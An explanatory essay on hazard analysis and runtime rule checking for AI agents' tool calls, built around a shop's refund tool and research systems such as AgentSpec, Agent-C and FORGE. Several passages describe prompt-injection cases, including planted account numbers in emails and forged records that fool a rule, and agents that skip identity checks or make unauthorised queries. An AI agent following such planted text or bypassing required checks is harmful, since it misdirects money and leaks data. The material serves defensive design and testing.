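STPA works through actions, while a second method, the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is better for working through the parameters. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, traces the method to the chemical company ICI in the early 1960s. ICI found that the quality of its safety reviews depended too heavily on who took part, and wanted a procedure that any competent team could follow. Other chemical companies adopted HAZOP after the Flixborough disaster, in which 28 people died.

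The team takes one part of the design at a time and states what it is supposed to do. It then combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed list of *guide words*, among them "none", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination suggests a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and existing protections. In the guide's example, a tanker pumps fuel to a ship at sea. For "no flow", the team identifies a closed valve that could starve the pump and damage it. "More flow" suggests a burst hose. "Reverse flow" suggests fuel siphoning back and spilling when someone disconnects the hose, so the team recommends a one-way valve.

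The parameters of a tool call can go through the same treatment.

| Guide word | `order_id` | `amount` | `account` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No order given | Zero, or left blank | No account given |
| More | Two orders in one request | 900 dollars for a 90-dollar lamp | A second account added |
| Less | A digit missing | 9 dollars for a 90-dollar lamp | A digit missing |
| Reverse | No clear meaning | Minus 90 dollars | The shop's own account |
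| Other than | Another customer's order | 90 in the wrong currency | A stranger's account |

Some of these are trivial, and the software may already reject a blank amount. "Reverse" is less obvious. The rule "amount at most 200 dollars" allows a refund of minus 90 dollars, or even minus 5,000, because both are below 200. Depending on how the payment software treats a negative refund, the shop might charge the customer. Someone worried about refunds that are too large could easily write that rule without considering negative ones.

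Pumfrey adapted the guide words to software, using omission, commission (an output that should not have occurred), early, late, coarse and subtle. In one trial, Pumfrey and two British Aerospace engineers examined a few data flows in an existing naval gun-control system that the company was connecting to a new ship. They filled about fifteen pages with some seventy entries. Few entries called for design changes. Most follow-up actions were questions about how the old system behaved, because nobody had recorded much of the reasoning behind it. A shop that runs the exercise on its payment software should expect something similar. Its staff may not know, for example, what the software does with a negative refund until they try it.

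It is harder to say how many problems these methods find that people would otherwise have missed. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older techniques, STPA found every cause that the others found and many more, often related to software, at lower cost. But they advocate the method, and the comparisons were with other formal analyses. In Pumfrey's trials, the engineers almost always knew about the most serious problems before the analysis began, and some resented spending so long confirming them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues for using hazard analysis on machine-learning systems but acknowledges that it takes substantial time and effort. An afternoon with the two tables is probably worthwhile for a shop whose agent has one refund tool, but if the agent had two hundred tools, the shop would have to choose which ones to analyse.

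Another weakness listed in the Ministry of Defence's guide is that HAZOP concentrates on single failures and can overlook combinations, which is a serious problem for agents. Suppose the shop's agent can also update the bank account stored on a customer's profile, and the rules allow refunds to the stored account. A fraudster asks the agent to change the account and then asks for a refund. Each call looks fine on its own, so a team that reviews the tools one at a time may approve both.

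### A calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose STPA as a way to find harmful combinations of tool calls. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change events and send email. The user books an "STD treatment appointment" that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent sends a notification that reveals the appointment to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

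Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value timely news, so leaking private information and notifying people late are both losses. The researchers then derive two requirements from these losses, stated in ordinary language. Emails about an event must contain only its essential details and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else who is attending.

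Neither requirement is precise enough for a program to check, so the researchers restate them. Under the first specification, all details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Under the second, one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. Four kinds of rule then enforce the specifications:

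- A blocklist forbids certain flows of data or sequences of calls, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist requires certain calls, such as the notifications after a change.
- An allowlist lets safe calls run without confirmation, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- A confirmation rule refers doubtful cases to the user, who might for example want to include a private detail.

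The restated privacy rule has a clear advantage over a judge model, because no one has to recognise that the appointment's title is sensitive. Bob is not attending the appointment, so the rule bars the agent from sending him its title. But the rule is also stricter than the original requirement. The agent chose three o'clock because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. Read literally, the first specification could block the email that the second requires, unless the user releases it.

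The mustlist is subject to the limit that Schneider proved for monitors. If the agent stops working after it moves the meeting, Bob won't be notified unless some other program sends the message.

Doshi and colleagues tested the design as a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible run of the model up to a fixed length for violations of a stated property. Without the rules, it quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email address. With the rules, it found none, and the modelled agent could still complete useful tasks, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and notifying the participants without a leak.

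The test involved no working agent and no real email. The researchers still planned to build the software that would intercept the calls and to measure how many risky interactions the process catches in practice. The result shows that the rules exclude the leak the researchers had already thought of, in runs up to the size the analyser explored. They have yet to test whether STPA would lead another team to think of it.

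### Failures in industrial control systems

There is older evidence that the early work of deciding what a system should do is where many failures begin. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. The incidents included crushings, amputations, gas releases and a faulty radiation shield. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the primary causes:

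| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In about 15 of the 34 cases, the main fault lay in the specification. In about seven more, someone had changed the system after it went into service. Similarly, if the shop starts accepting loyalty points or gives its agent a new tool, the old list of unsafe actions may no longer fit.

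The figures are old and come from a small, selective set of incidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis from its 1995 first edition unchanged, though HSE still considered the findings valid. It presents the incidents as case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented, and its stated aim was to raise awareness. Incidents picked for that purpose are unlikely to be a fair sample of all control-system failures, and may well over-represent mistakes that look avoidable afterwards. Hindsight also makes it easy to blame the specification, since a better one would have ruled out almost any accident.

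The evidence also applies to AI agents only by analogy. None of the incidents involved a language model, and a machine guard does not have to handle a caller that words its request differently each time. The analogy is closer for the validation layer, which is itself a fixed program. The HSE figures are a good reason to spend time on the specification before writing code, but they do not justify predicting that 44% of an agent's harmful actions will come from gaps in its rules.

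### Hazards nobody imagined, and harms nobody agrees on

A list of headings can prompt ideas, but people still have to identify the specific cases. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to enumerate all possible harms from AI systems, and treats the most detailed levels of its own hazard catalogue as open-ended. It recommends drawing ideas from collections of past incidents, which helps with hazards that have already caused harm. Doshi and colleagues narrow the task instead. They argue that a general-purpose agent does too many things for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely, and that a calendar agent is more manageable.

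Language models can help fill in the tables and may suggest cases that the staff would have missed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* recommends them mainly to save effort. But models can also leave things out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model as a safety-relevant system and applies STPA to it. The analysis produced 29 principles for the tool and the people and programs around it, but someone still has to check that analysis for omissions.

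Imagining more outcomes would not settle which ones count as harms. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders choose the losses and note that management, government regulations or customers may define those losses. In practice, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically consult designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a loss in terms of what "the affected parties" do not want, which would include people whom analysts don't consult.

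The wording of the losses can change the rules. If only the shop's managers write the list, they may well include L1 and forget L2, and a late refund then does not appear as a hazard. It would appear if customers took part. The two groups might still disagree about whether the agent should hold a suspicious refund for a week while someone investigates, which would stop some fraud but leave some honest customers short of money when their rent is due. Analysts using STPA can list both losses and rank them once the people involved have chosen their priorities, but the shop has to decide how many delayed refunds it will accept to prevent one fraudulent refund.

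## Choosing what a rule can see and what happens when it has no answer

The shop now has a list of refunds its agent must not make. A rule can block them only if the validation layer receives the facts that distinguish them from ordinary refunds. The shop has to choose which facts to give that layer and what should happen when they don't settle the case.

### Cases that look the same to a rule

The 200-dollar limit allowed the 150-dollar refund on the unpaid order because the rule checks only the amount, which is the same whether or not the customer paid. The rule must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

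More generally, let *o(s, a)* be the information that the rule receives about action *a* in state *s*. The verdict depends on nothing else, so

if *o(s₁, a₁)* = *o(s₂, a₂)*, then *E(s₁, a₁)* = *E(s₂, a₂)*.

If the required policy allows one of these actions and forbids the other, exactly one of them is a specification gap, no matter how carefully someone writes the rule.

The number of errors depends on how common each case is. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds of 150 dollars in a year, 990 on paid orders and 10 on unpaid ones. A rule that receives only the amount can either allow them all, wrongly allowing 10, or block them all, wrongly blocking 990. If the rule also receives an accurate payment record, it can decide all 1,000 correctly.

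Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, because the rule doesn't have to use it, but it does give the shop more facts to keep accurate.

### Four versions of the refund check

The table adds information to the shop's check one kind at a time. In this example, refunds normally go to the account that paid, but a customer whose card has expired may name another account.

| Information the rule receives | Condition it can now apply | Harmful refund it newly blocks | Harmful refund it still allows |
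|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | The amount is at most 200 dollars | 900 dollars for a 90-dollar lamp | 150 dollars on an order nobody paid for |
| Parameters and database records | The customer paid, and the money goes to the same account unless the card has expired | 150 dollars on the unpaid order | 80 dollars to a stranger who asks for a refund on a customer's order, where the card has expired |
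| The same, plus the order of earlier actions | The person passed an identity check earlier in the conversation | 80 dollars to the stranger | 80 dollars to an account number that a fraudster planted in a document |
| The same, plus provenance | The new account number came from the customer | 80 dollars to the planted account | 80 dollars for a lamp that the customer broke at home and reported as damaged in the post |

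To distinguish a planted account number from one the customer typed, a rule needs *provenance*, the record of which inputs and earlier events influenced the action. In an honest conversation, the customer passes the identity check, attaches the courier's email about the damage, and types in a new account number. In the harmful one, hidden text in the email contains a different account number, and the agent uses that instead. The agent makes the same tool calls in the same order both times, and the shop's records are identical. Neither account number is on file, so the number itself doesn't show which is right.

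The broken lamp stays out of reach at every level, because no database records where it broke.

These levels overlap. If the shop saves the result of each identity check in its database, a rule that reads the database can use that part of the history. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary software with its own memory could do the same checks as a specialised rule language, but they argue that the language makes such checks easier to inspect and reuse.

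The researchers also measured the value of giving a rule one extra fact, using recorded runs of a banking agent, some of which contained planted instructions. A rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. The researchers then gave the rule a list of the accounts that had already appeared as senders or recipients, and had it flag only transfers to other accounts. This reduced the share of harmless runs flagged to 24.0%, but the rule also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs in this test, but in a larger pool of 700 from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

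It also gave attackers something to forge. When Kekatos and colleagues planted text that resembled an account record, the rule accepted the attacker's account as familiar in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept an account only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made, and none of the tested forgeries worked. On runs without forgeries, the two versions caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms, so testing only on those runs would not have shown which version was sound.

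### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

AgentSpec, the rule language designed by Wang and colleagues, attaches each rule to an event. The shop's rule about unpaid orders could look like this:

```
rule @unpaid_order
trigger issue_refund
check !order_is_paid
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check, here a proposed refund. The next line gives the condition, with `!` meaning "not", and the line after it gives the response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, tell the model to reconsider, or carry out a different action.

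`order_is_paid` is a *predicate*, a small program that someone has to write and that returns true or false. A predicate can use the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and the shop could write this one to look up the payment record. The rule above is easy to read, but whether it works depends on the predicate's code, which the rule doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time.

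| Agent | Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 25 kinds of risky instruction, 30 of each | Caught over 90% of unsafe programs | Caught 87.26% of risky programs |
| Household robot | Ten kinds of hazard, such as fire | No hazardous task completed | Precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| Self-driving car | Eight situations in which the car had broken traffic rules | 100% compliance | Prevented violations in five of eight |

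The coding agent's results show how much "over 90%" depends on what counts as unsafe. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Most of the other 89 came from two categories where the programs lacked the fault the agent had been told to write. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, including all the flagged programs in four categories.

The robot's rules had a modest cost. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

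The car's 100% figure measures compliance with the rules the researchers supplied. They took both the rules and the eight situations from the same earlier project, so the result shows that AgentSpec can enforce traffic rules someone has already worked out, but not how the car would handle situations those rules leave out.

Most of o1's mistakes were specification gaps. When asked to protect important system files, it wrote a rule that covered only the files named in its examples. When told not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, it banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. One of its speed limits for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. The results for the robot are hard to interpret because the paper reports 95.56% as both the precision (the share of flagged tasks that were risky) and the share of risky tasks caught. The share caught is normally the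 recall, which the paper reports as 70.96%. If that recall figure is right, the rules missed about three in ten risky tasks.

### Agent-C: constraints on order

Some policies mainly specify what must happen first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who wants to return a digital camera. The store's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. An agent safeguarded by a judge model looked up the order without confirming identity and disclosed its details to the customer.

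Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language for such constraints. Slightly simplified, a rule for the shop might be:

```
before(issue_refund(order_id),
       f: find_customer(email),
       output(f) == state(owner_of(order_id)))
```

The rule requires a call to `find_customer` at some point before the refund, and the customer found must own the order. Without the ownership condition, a fraudster could pass the identity check with their own details and then ask for a refund on someone else's order.

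Agent-C applies its rules while the model is still writing the tool call. It translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether the proposed call is consistent with them. If it isn't, Agent-C makes the model rewrite part of the call, or the whole call if the provider doesn't share the model's word-by-word probabilities. In the camera example, this leads the agent to identify the customer first.

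On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. As with AgentSpec's car, the 100% measures compliance only with the rules in the system.

Two of the rules printed in the paper differ from the policies they encode. The identity policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postal code, but the printed rule accepts only an email lookup. On its own, it would wrongly block a customer who gave a name and postal code. The refund policy allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`, without checking whose card it is. It would therefore allow a refund to a stranger's gift card,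 though other parts of the store's software might reject it.

Rules about order must also define "before" carefully. Suppose a coding agent must run a security scan before it publishes code. If it scans the code, edits it and then publishes, the scan came first but did not cover the edits. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule for this case that requires scans of every recent edit. Sometimes the age of an earlier event matters too. In one rule by Kekatos and colleagues, a person's consent to export data lasts 24 hours, so the same export is acceptable 12 hours after the consent but a violation after 48.

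### FORGE: a graph of influences

FORGE, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, is designed for rules about provenance. It keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first may have influenced the second. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A rule against planted account numbers could be:

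```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), NewAccount(a), Tainted(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks untrusted input, such as an attached email, as tainted. The second marks everything that depends on that input as tainted too, through any number of steps. The third blocks a refund to a new account if it is tainted.

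This rule stops the fraud but also blocks legitimate actions. A language model reads the whole conversation each time it writes, so FORGE records its output as depending on every earlier message. Once the agent has opened the courier's email, everything it writes counts as tainted, including a refund to the account number that the honest customer typed in. Leaving arrows out of the graph would be worse, because the rule could then fail to detect a real influence.

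A more precise rule checks where each value came from. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. Their provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The broader policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and every version in the table also used a prompt that kept repeating the user's request.

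| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Plus a short list of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Plus FORGE with the broad policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Plus FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Compared with the short list of tools, it stopped about two more attacks per hundred, but the agent completed eleven fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that sends large bank transfers but not for one that books meeting rooms. Newer models may also resist more of these attacks unaided, which would reduce the benefit of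 the rules.

FORGE did better on tasks that required the agent to follow rules. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on simulated airline customer service and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the agent an explanation, so the agent can correct its mistake and continue. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

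In another test, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Their answers were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE.

### What existing benchmarks fail to record

Rules that depend on what happened earlier in a run are hard to test without a record of that run. Kekatos and colleagues checked the recorded runs from three collections used in agent safety research against rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval". They ran no live agents, so their results show which recorded actions a rule would have flagged, but not how an agent would have responded.

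Explicit approvals were almost entirely absent. They appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC (a collection of multi-step attacks), and 2 of 571 in R-Judge (a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe). None of the three recorded the time of each action, the state of the database before and after it, or whether the action was reversible.

Because approvals were missing, the approval rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type. On AgentDojo, they caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, and a simple list of risky tool names would have done the same.

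Better record-keeping would not have helped on AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything after that. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with about seven user messages each, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. A shop's agent could ask the customer to confirm a doubtful account number, but no user on AgentDojo is there to answer, so the 62.5% in the FORGE results may understate what the same rules would achieve in a real conversation.

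Kekatos and colleagues propose that each record include twelve fields, among them the time, the source of the information, the approval the action relied on, and the state before and after. A shop that wants rules about order or provenance could start by saving these fields for its own agent, because it can't test such rules on past conversations without them.

### Permitted lists, forbidden lists and default decisions

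Even a rule with access to plenty of information covers only some actions. The *default decision* is what the validation layer does when no rule allows or denies an action. In FORGE, rules can produce reasons to allow an action and reasons to deny it. FORGE blocks the action if there is any reason to deny it, runs it if there are only reasons to allow it, and applies the operator's chosen default if there are neither.

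When an action matches no rule, a system can either allow it, which makes the rules a list of forbidden actions, or block it, which makes them a list of permitted ones. AgentSpec allows actions that match no rule.

A list of forbidden targets can miss things that need protection. The o1 rule that protected only the files named in its examples let the agent damage similar, unnamed files. One of Wang and colleagues' hand-written rules for the robot instead lists the things it may pour liquid on, such as houseplants. This rule stops the robot from pouring water on a laptop, even though nobody listed laptops, but it also stops the robot from watering a plant that someone forgot to list.

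An incomplete allowlist can stop an agent from working at all. Google's gateway for agents blocks unlisted connections by default, which could cut agents off from services they need in order to run. According to Google's *Driving Developer Excellence*, the company rewrote its setup instructions to permit essential Google services automatically.

A missing fact can also change a verdict, and the direction depends on how the author phrased the rule. Datalog treats anything that it can't establish from the supplied facts as false. Compare two rules that the shop might write for unpaid orders:

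- Deny the refund if the order is marked unpaid.
- Deny the refund unless the order is marked paid.

The two rules give the same verdicts when the payment record is complete. If an order's record is missing, the first allows the refund and the second blocks it. The second is usually safer for payments. Both rules forbid something, so a cautious default would not protect a shop that had written the first one along with a general rule permitting small refunds.

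### When the check cannot run

Sometimes the validation layer cannot apply its rules because it has crashed or lost its connection to the payment records. The layer *fails open* if actions then go ahead unchecked, and *fails closed* if it blocks them.

Failing closed suits refunds, since a customer can usually wait an hour for money. It is riskier for an agent that orders urgent medicines, unless ward staff have another way to place the order. The sample setup in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a guide to the company's judge-model service for agents, fails closed. Google has also changed its sample code for a related text-screening product to fail closed, and added advice on weighing security against delay.

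Failing closed helps only when traffic reaches the check, so it doesn't fix failures of complete mediation. Google's gateway forwards a request to the judge if the request's address matches a pattern set by the operator, and Google Cloud tells operators to make sure the pattern covers every model service their agents use. The judge also doesn't examine streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them.

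A check can also use outdated information. If the agent reads an untrusted email and proposes a refund a moment later, FORGE's graph might not yet include the email. FORGE therefore waits until its copy of the graph includes everything that led to the action. The wait is normally short, and in the airline test the median decision took less than a millisecond.

### Questions that need a judge or a person

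Some requirements are hard to check with rules even when all the relevant information is available. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance. In most of the unsafe records, the harm lay in the meaning of the text, as with bad advice or leaks of private information. The shop would face the same problem if it required its agent to offer goodwill refunds only for "a serious inconvenience". The customer's message may describe the inconvenience in full, but no simple test on the words will show whether it was serious.

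A judge model can at least attempt to answer such questions. Google's semantic governance policies, which were available as a preview in November 2026, let a company write its requirements in ordinary English. According to Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview*, a language model receives the conversation, the list of tools and each proposed tool call, and compares the call with the company's requirements and the user's request. The call must pass both comparisons. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the judge should block the email even if no company rule mentions it.

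Google leaves the requirements in English instead of translating them into a rule language, so this design avoids translation errors like the gift-card one. The judge still has to interpret the English each time. Google Cloud advises customers to state exact limits and avoid phrases such as "try to avoid", because the wording affects the verdicts.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance agent with one such requirement: quarterly results may go only to company addresses until they are officially announced. In Google's example, the judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted in the article, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. Sehrawat recommends reviewing them in a non-blocking trial mode before relying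 on them.

Even a long trial of a judge can't give the certainty of a fixed rule. Google Cloud gives an 80-dollar refund limit as an example requirement for its judge, but a fixed rule suits that limit better, because a judge that blocked every 81-dollar refund in the trial might still allow the next one.

One rule can also combine the two. FORGE lets a Datalog rule call a classifier, so the shop could deny any goodwill refund over 20 dollars unless a model rates the inconvenience as serious. The rule would check the amount exactly but rely on the model's estimate of seriousness. Palumbo and colleagues note that their rules have to turn such a rating into a yes or no, which discards the model's uncertainty. If the shop sets the cut-off at 50%, a complaint rated 51% likely to be serious would count the same as one rated 99% likely.

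Like a rule, a judge cannot separate cases that look identical in the information it receives. Sehrawat tells companies to put the date of the earnings announcement in the agent's instructions, because otherwise the judge cannot determine whether the results are still secret. If an honest customer and a dishonest one send the same message about a broken lamp, a judge that reads only the conversation cannot tell them apart.

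A person can find out more about the lamp, for example by asking for a photograph or phoning the courier. This is the best argument for human approval when facts are missing, but it holds only if the reviewer has the time and means to find them. A reviewer who sees only the agent's proposed refund and an "approve" button has no more information than the rule had. Reviewers also miss things, as Anthropic's test of dangerous coding commands showed, and people can get used to clicking through warnings.

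An approval also has to apply to the right action. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying each one to an exact recipient and amount. If the shop's manager approves an 80-dollar refund to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the validation layer should require a new approval.

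## Setting numerical limits

The online shop took its $200 refund limit from a policy for human clerks, and nobody has checked whether it suits an agent. Any limit blocks some refunds that the shop owes and allows some that it doesn't. Raising the limit makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the shop has to compare the harm each one does.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

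Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds a year, and 100 of them are mistaken. The table gives invented figures for their sizes.

| Size of refund | Genuine | Mistaken | Average mistaken refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 dollars | 7,000 | 30 | 60 dollars |
| Over 100, up to 200 | 2,000 | 20 | 150 dollars |
| Over 200, up to 500 | 800 | 20 | 350 dollars |
| Over 500 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 dollars |

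When the limit blocks a refund, a staff member reviews it and pays it if it is genuine. Each genuine refund that is blocked costs the shop $15 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the limit allows a mistaken refund, the shop loses the whole amount. For simplicity, suppose that staff catch every mistaken refund the limit blocks and that checking those refunds costs nothing.

The yearly cost of a limit *L* is then

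*C(L)* = 15 × *G(L)* + *M(L)*,

where *G(L)* is the number of genuine refunds larger than *L*, and *M(L)* is the total value of the mistaken refunds of *L* or less.

| Limit | Genuine refunds blocked | Cost of blocking them | Lost on mistaken refunds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 2,900 | 43,500 dollars | 1,800 dollars | 45,300 dollars |
| 200 dollars | 900 | 13,500 dollars | 4,800 dollars | 18,300 dollars |
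| 500 dollars | 100 | 1,500 dollars | 11,800 dollars | 13,300 dollars |

The 500-dollar limit is the cheapest of the three. The 100-dollar limit costs more than having no limit, which would cost 41,800 dollars. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 dollars lets through 800 more genuine refunds, which saves 12,000 dollars, and 20 more mistaken ones, which cost 7,000 dollars.

This result depends heavily on numbers that the shop has to guess. The 200-dollar limit becomes cheaper than the 500-dollar one if each delay costs less than 8.75 dollars instead of 15, or if the agent makes twice as many mistakes of every size. The choice between the two limits depends on only 20 mistaken refunds a year, and a change of model could easily double or halve that number.

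The sums also depend on the mistakes staying the same wherever the shop sets the limit. If dishonest customers requested the 30 largest mistaken refunds and learned to ask for one dollar less than the limit, the 500-dollar limit would cost 28,270 dollars a year and the 200-dollar limit would cost 24,270. The lower limit would then be better.

Yearly averages can hide a single loss that might bankrupt the shop, such as a mistaken refund of 50,000 dollars. The shop may therefore want to base its limit on the largest loss it can bear, even if such a mistake is very unlikely.

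Giving the rule another fact can also help more than moving the limit, as the payment record did with unpaid orders.

### Limits based on past data

The shop could skip these calculations and set the limit just above its usual refunds. About 99% of the genuine refunds in the example are 500 dollars or less, so a limit that lets 99% through would be 500 dollars. This is also the cheapest of the three limits, but only by coincidence, because this method doesn't account for the cost of a delay or the number of mistakes. It would still give 500 dollars if mistakes doubled and 200 dollars became the better choice.

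Hospitals face the same problem with *smart infusion pumps*, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein and check the dose a nurse enters against limits in a *drug library*. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) set limits for a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki. They multiplied the highest usual dose of each drug by 1.1, which leaves doctors some room to round.

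For norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, the highest usual dose was 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the limit was 0.55. Some babies need only 0.1. If a nurse mistakenly programs 0.5 for one of them, five times the needed dose, it could be dangerous, but the pump gives no alert because the limit detects only doses that are unusual for the ward.

### Common faults

Even if the shop weighs its costs carefully, a limit can fail because its units don't match the tool's. If the payment tool counts in cents, the rule "amount at most 200" blocks every refund over two dollars, and the shop will soon notice. But if someone writes "at most 20,000" meaning cents, and the tool counts in dollars, the rule allows a refund of 20,000 dollars, and ordinary refunds will never reveal the error. Currencies cause a similar problem, since a refund of 190 pounds passes a limit of 200 even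 though it is worth more than 200 dollars. The shop can reduce both risks by naming the unit in the parameter, as in `amount_usd_cents`, and converting every amount to that unit before the comparison.

A limit on each action also does not limit the total. Ten refunds of $190 are each below the $200 limit, but together they cost the shop $1,900. To prevent this, the shop needs a second rule that limits the sum of recent refunds, and that rule must take past actions into account.

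The shop then has to decide which refunds to add up. A limit per order doesn't stop a customer who complains about ten orders, and a limit per customer doesn't stop a fraudster with ten accounts. A limit for the whole shop covers both cases, but once the agent reaches it, honest customers have to wait as well. The shop also has to choose the period. If a daily total resets at midnight, the agent can pay out the full amount at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

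A single limit for unlike cases is too loose for some and too strict for others. In a shop that sells lamps and sofas, a limit of 200 dollars is generous for lamps and far too low for sofas. Kuitunen and colleagues' limit for fentanyl, a strong painkiller, was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour for every baby. The usual range went up to 2 for full-term babies but only to 1 for premature ones, so a premature baby could receive twice the top of its range without an alert.

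People who set limits to prevent large values often forget to set lower limits too. The shop's rule allows a refund of minus 5,000 dollars. The Helsinki pumps had only upper limits, even though one of the six decimal-point errors in the unit's own records had given a baby a tenth of the intended dose. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers three years of pump records from another newborn unit, where about a third of the 15,720 alerts were for doses below a minimum.

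Finally, a limit can go out of date. If prices rise by a third, a 200-dollar limit will block many more genuine refunds. If the shop raises the limit to 500 dollars for the December returns and forgets to lower it, nothing will visibly go wrong in January, so the higher limit may stay for years.

### Hard and soft limits

A *hard limit* blocks the action, and the user cannot override it. A *soft limit* gives a warning that the user can override. The limits in the cost example were hard, because the agent could not exceed them and staff paid the genuine refunds separately. With a soft limit, someone supervising the agent would see a warning and could approve the refund with a click.

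Soft limits suit amounts that are suspicious but often correct, though most of the warnings they produce may be false. In the example, a soft limit of 200 dollars would produce 950 warnings a year, 900 of them for genuine refunds. A supervisor who has clicked through many false warnings may well click through a correct one. A soft limit of 500 dollars would produce only 130 warnings, of which 30 would be correct, so each warning would deserve more attention. The shop could combine a soft limit of 500 dollars with a hard limit of 2,000.

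It also matters who can override the warning. If the validation layer sends it to an agent that can repeat the call with a parameter such as `confirm=true`, nothing outside the model enforces the limit. The warning then works like an instruction in the prompt, which the model may or may not follow.

### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell 58 million dollars of European shares on a British public holiday, but created an order for 444 billion dollars. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explain how part of the order reached the market.

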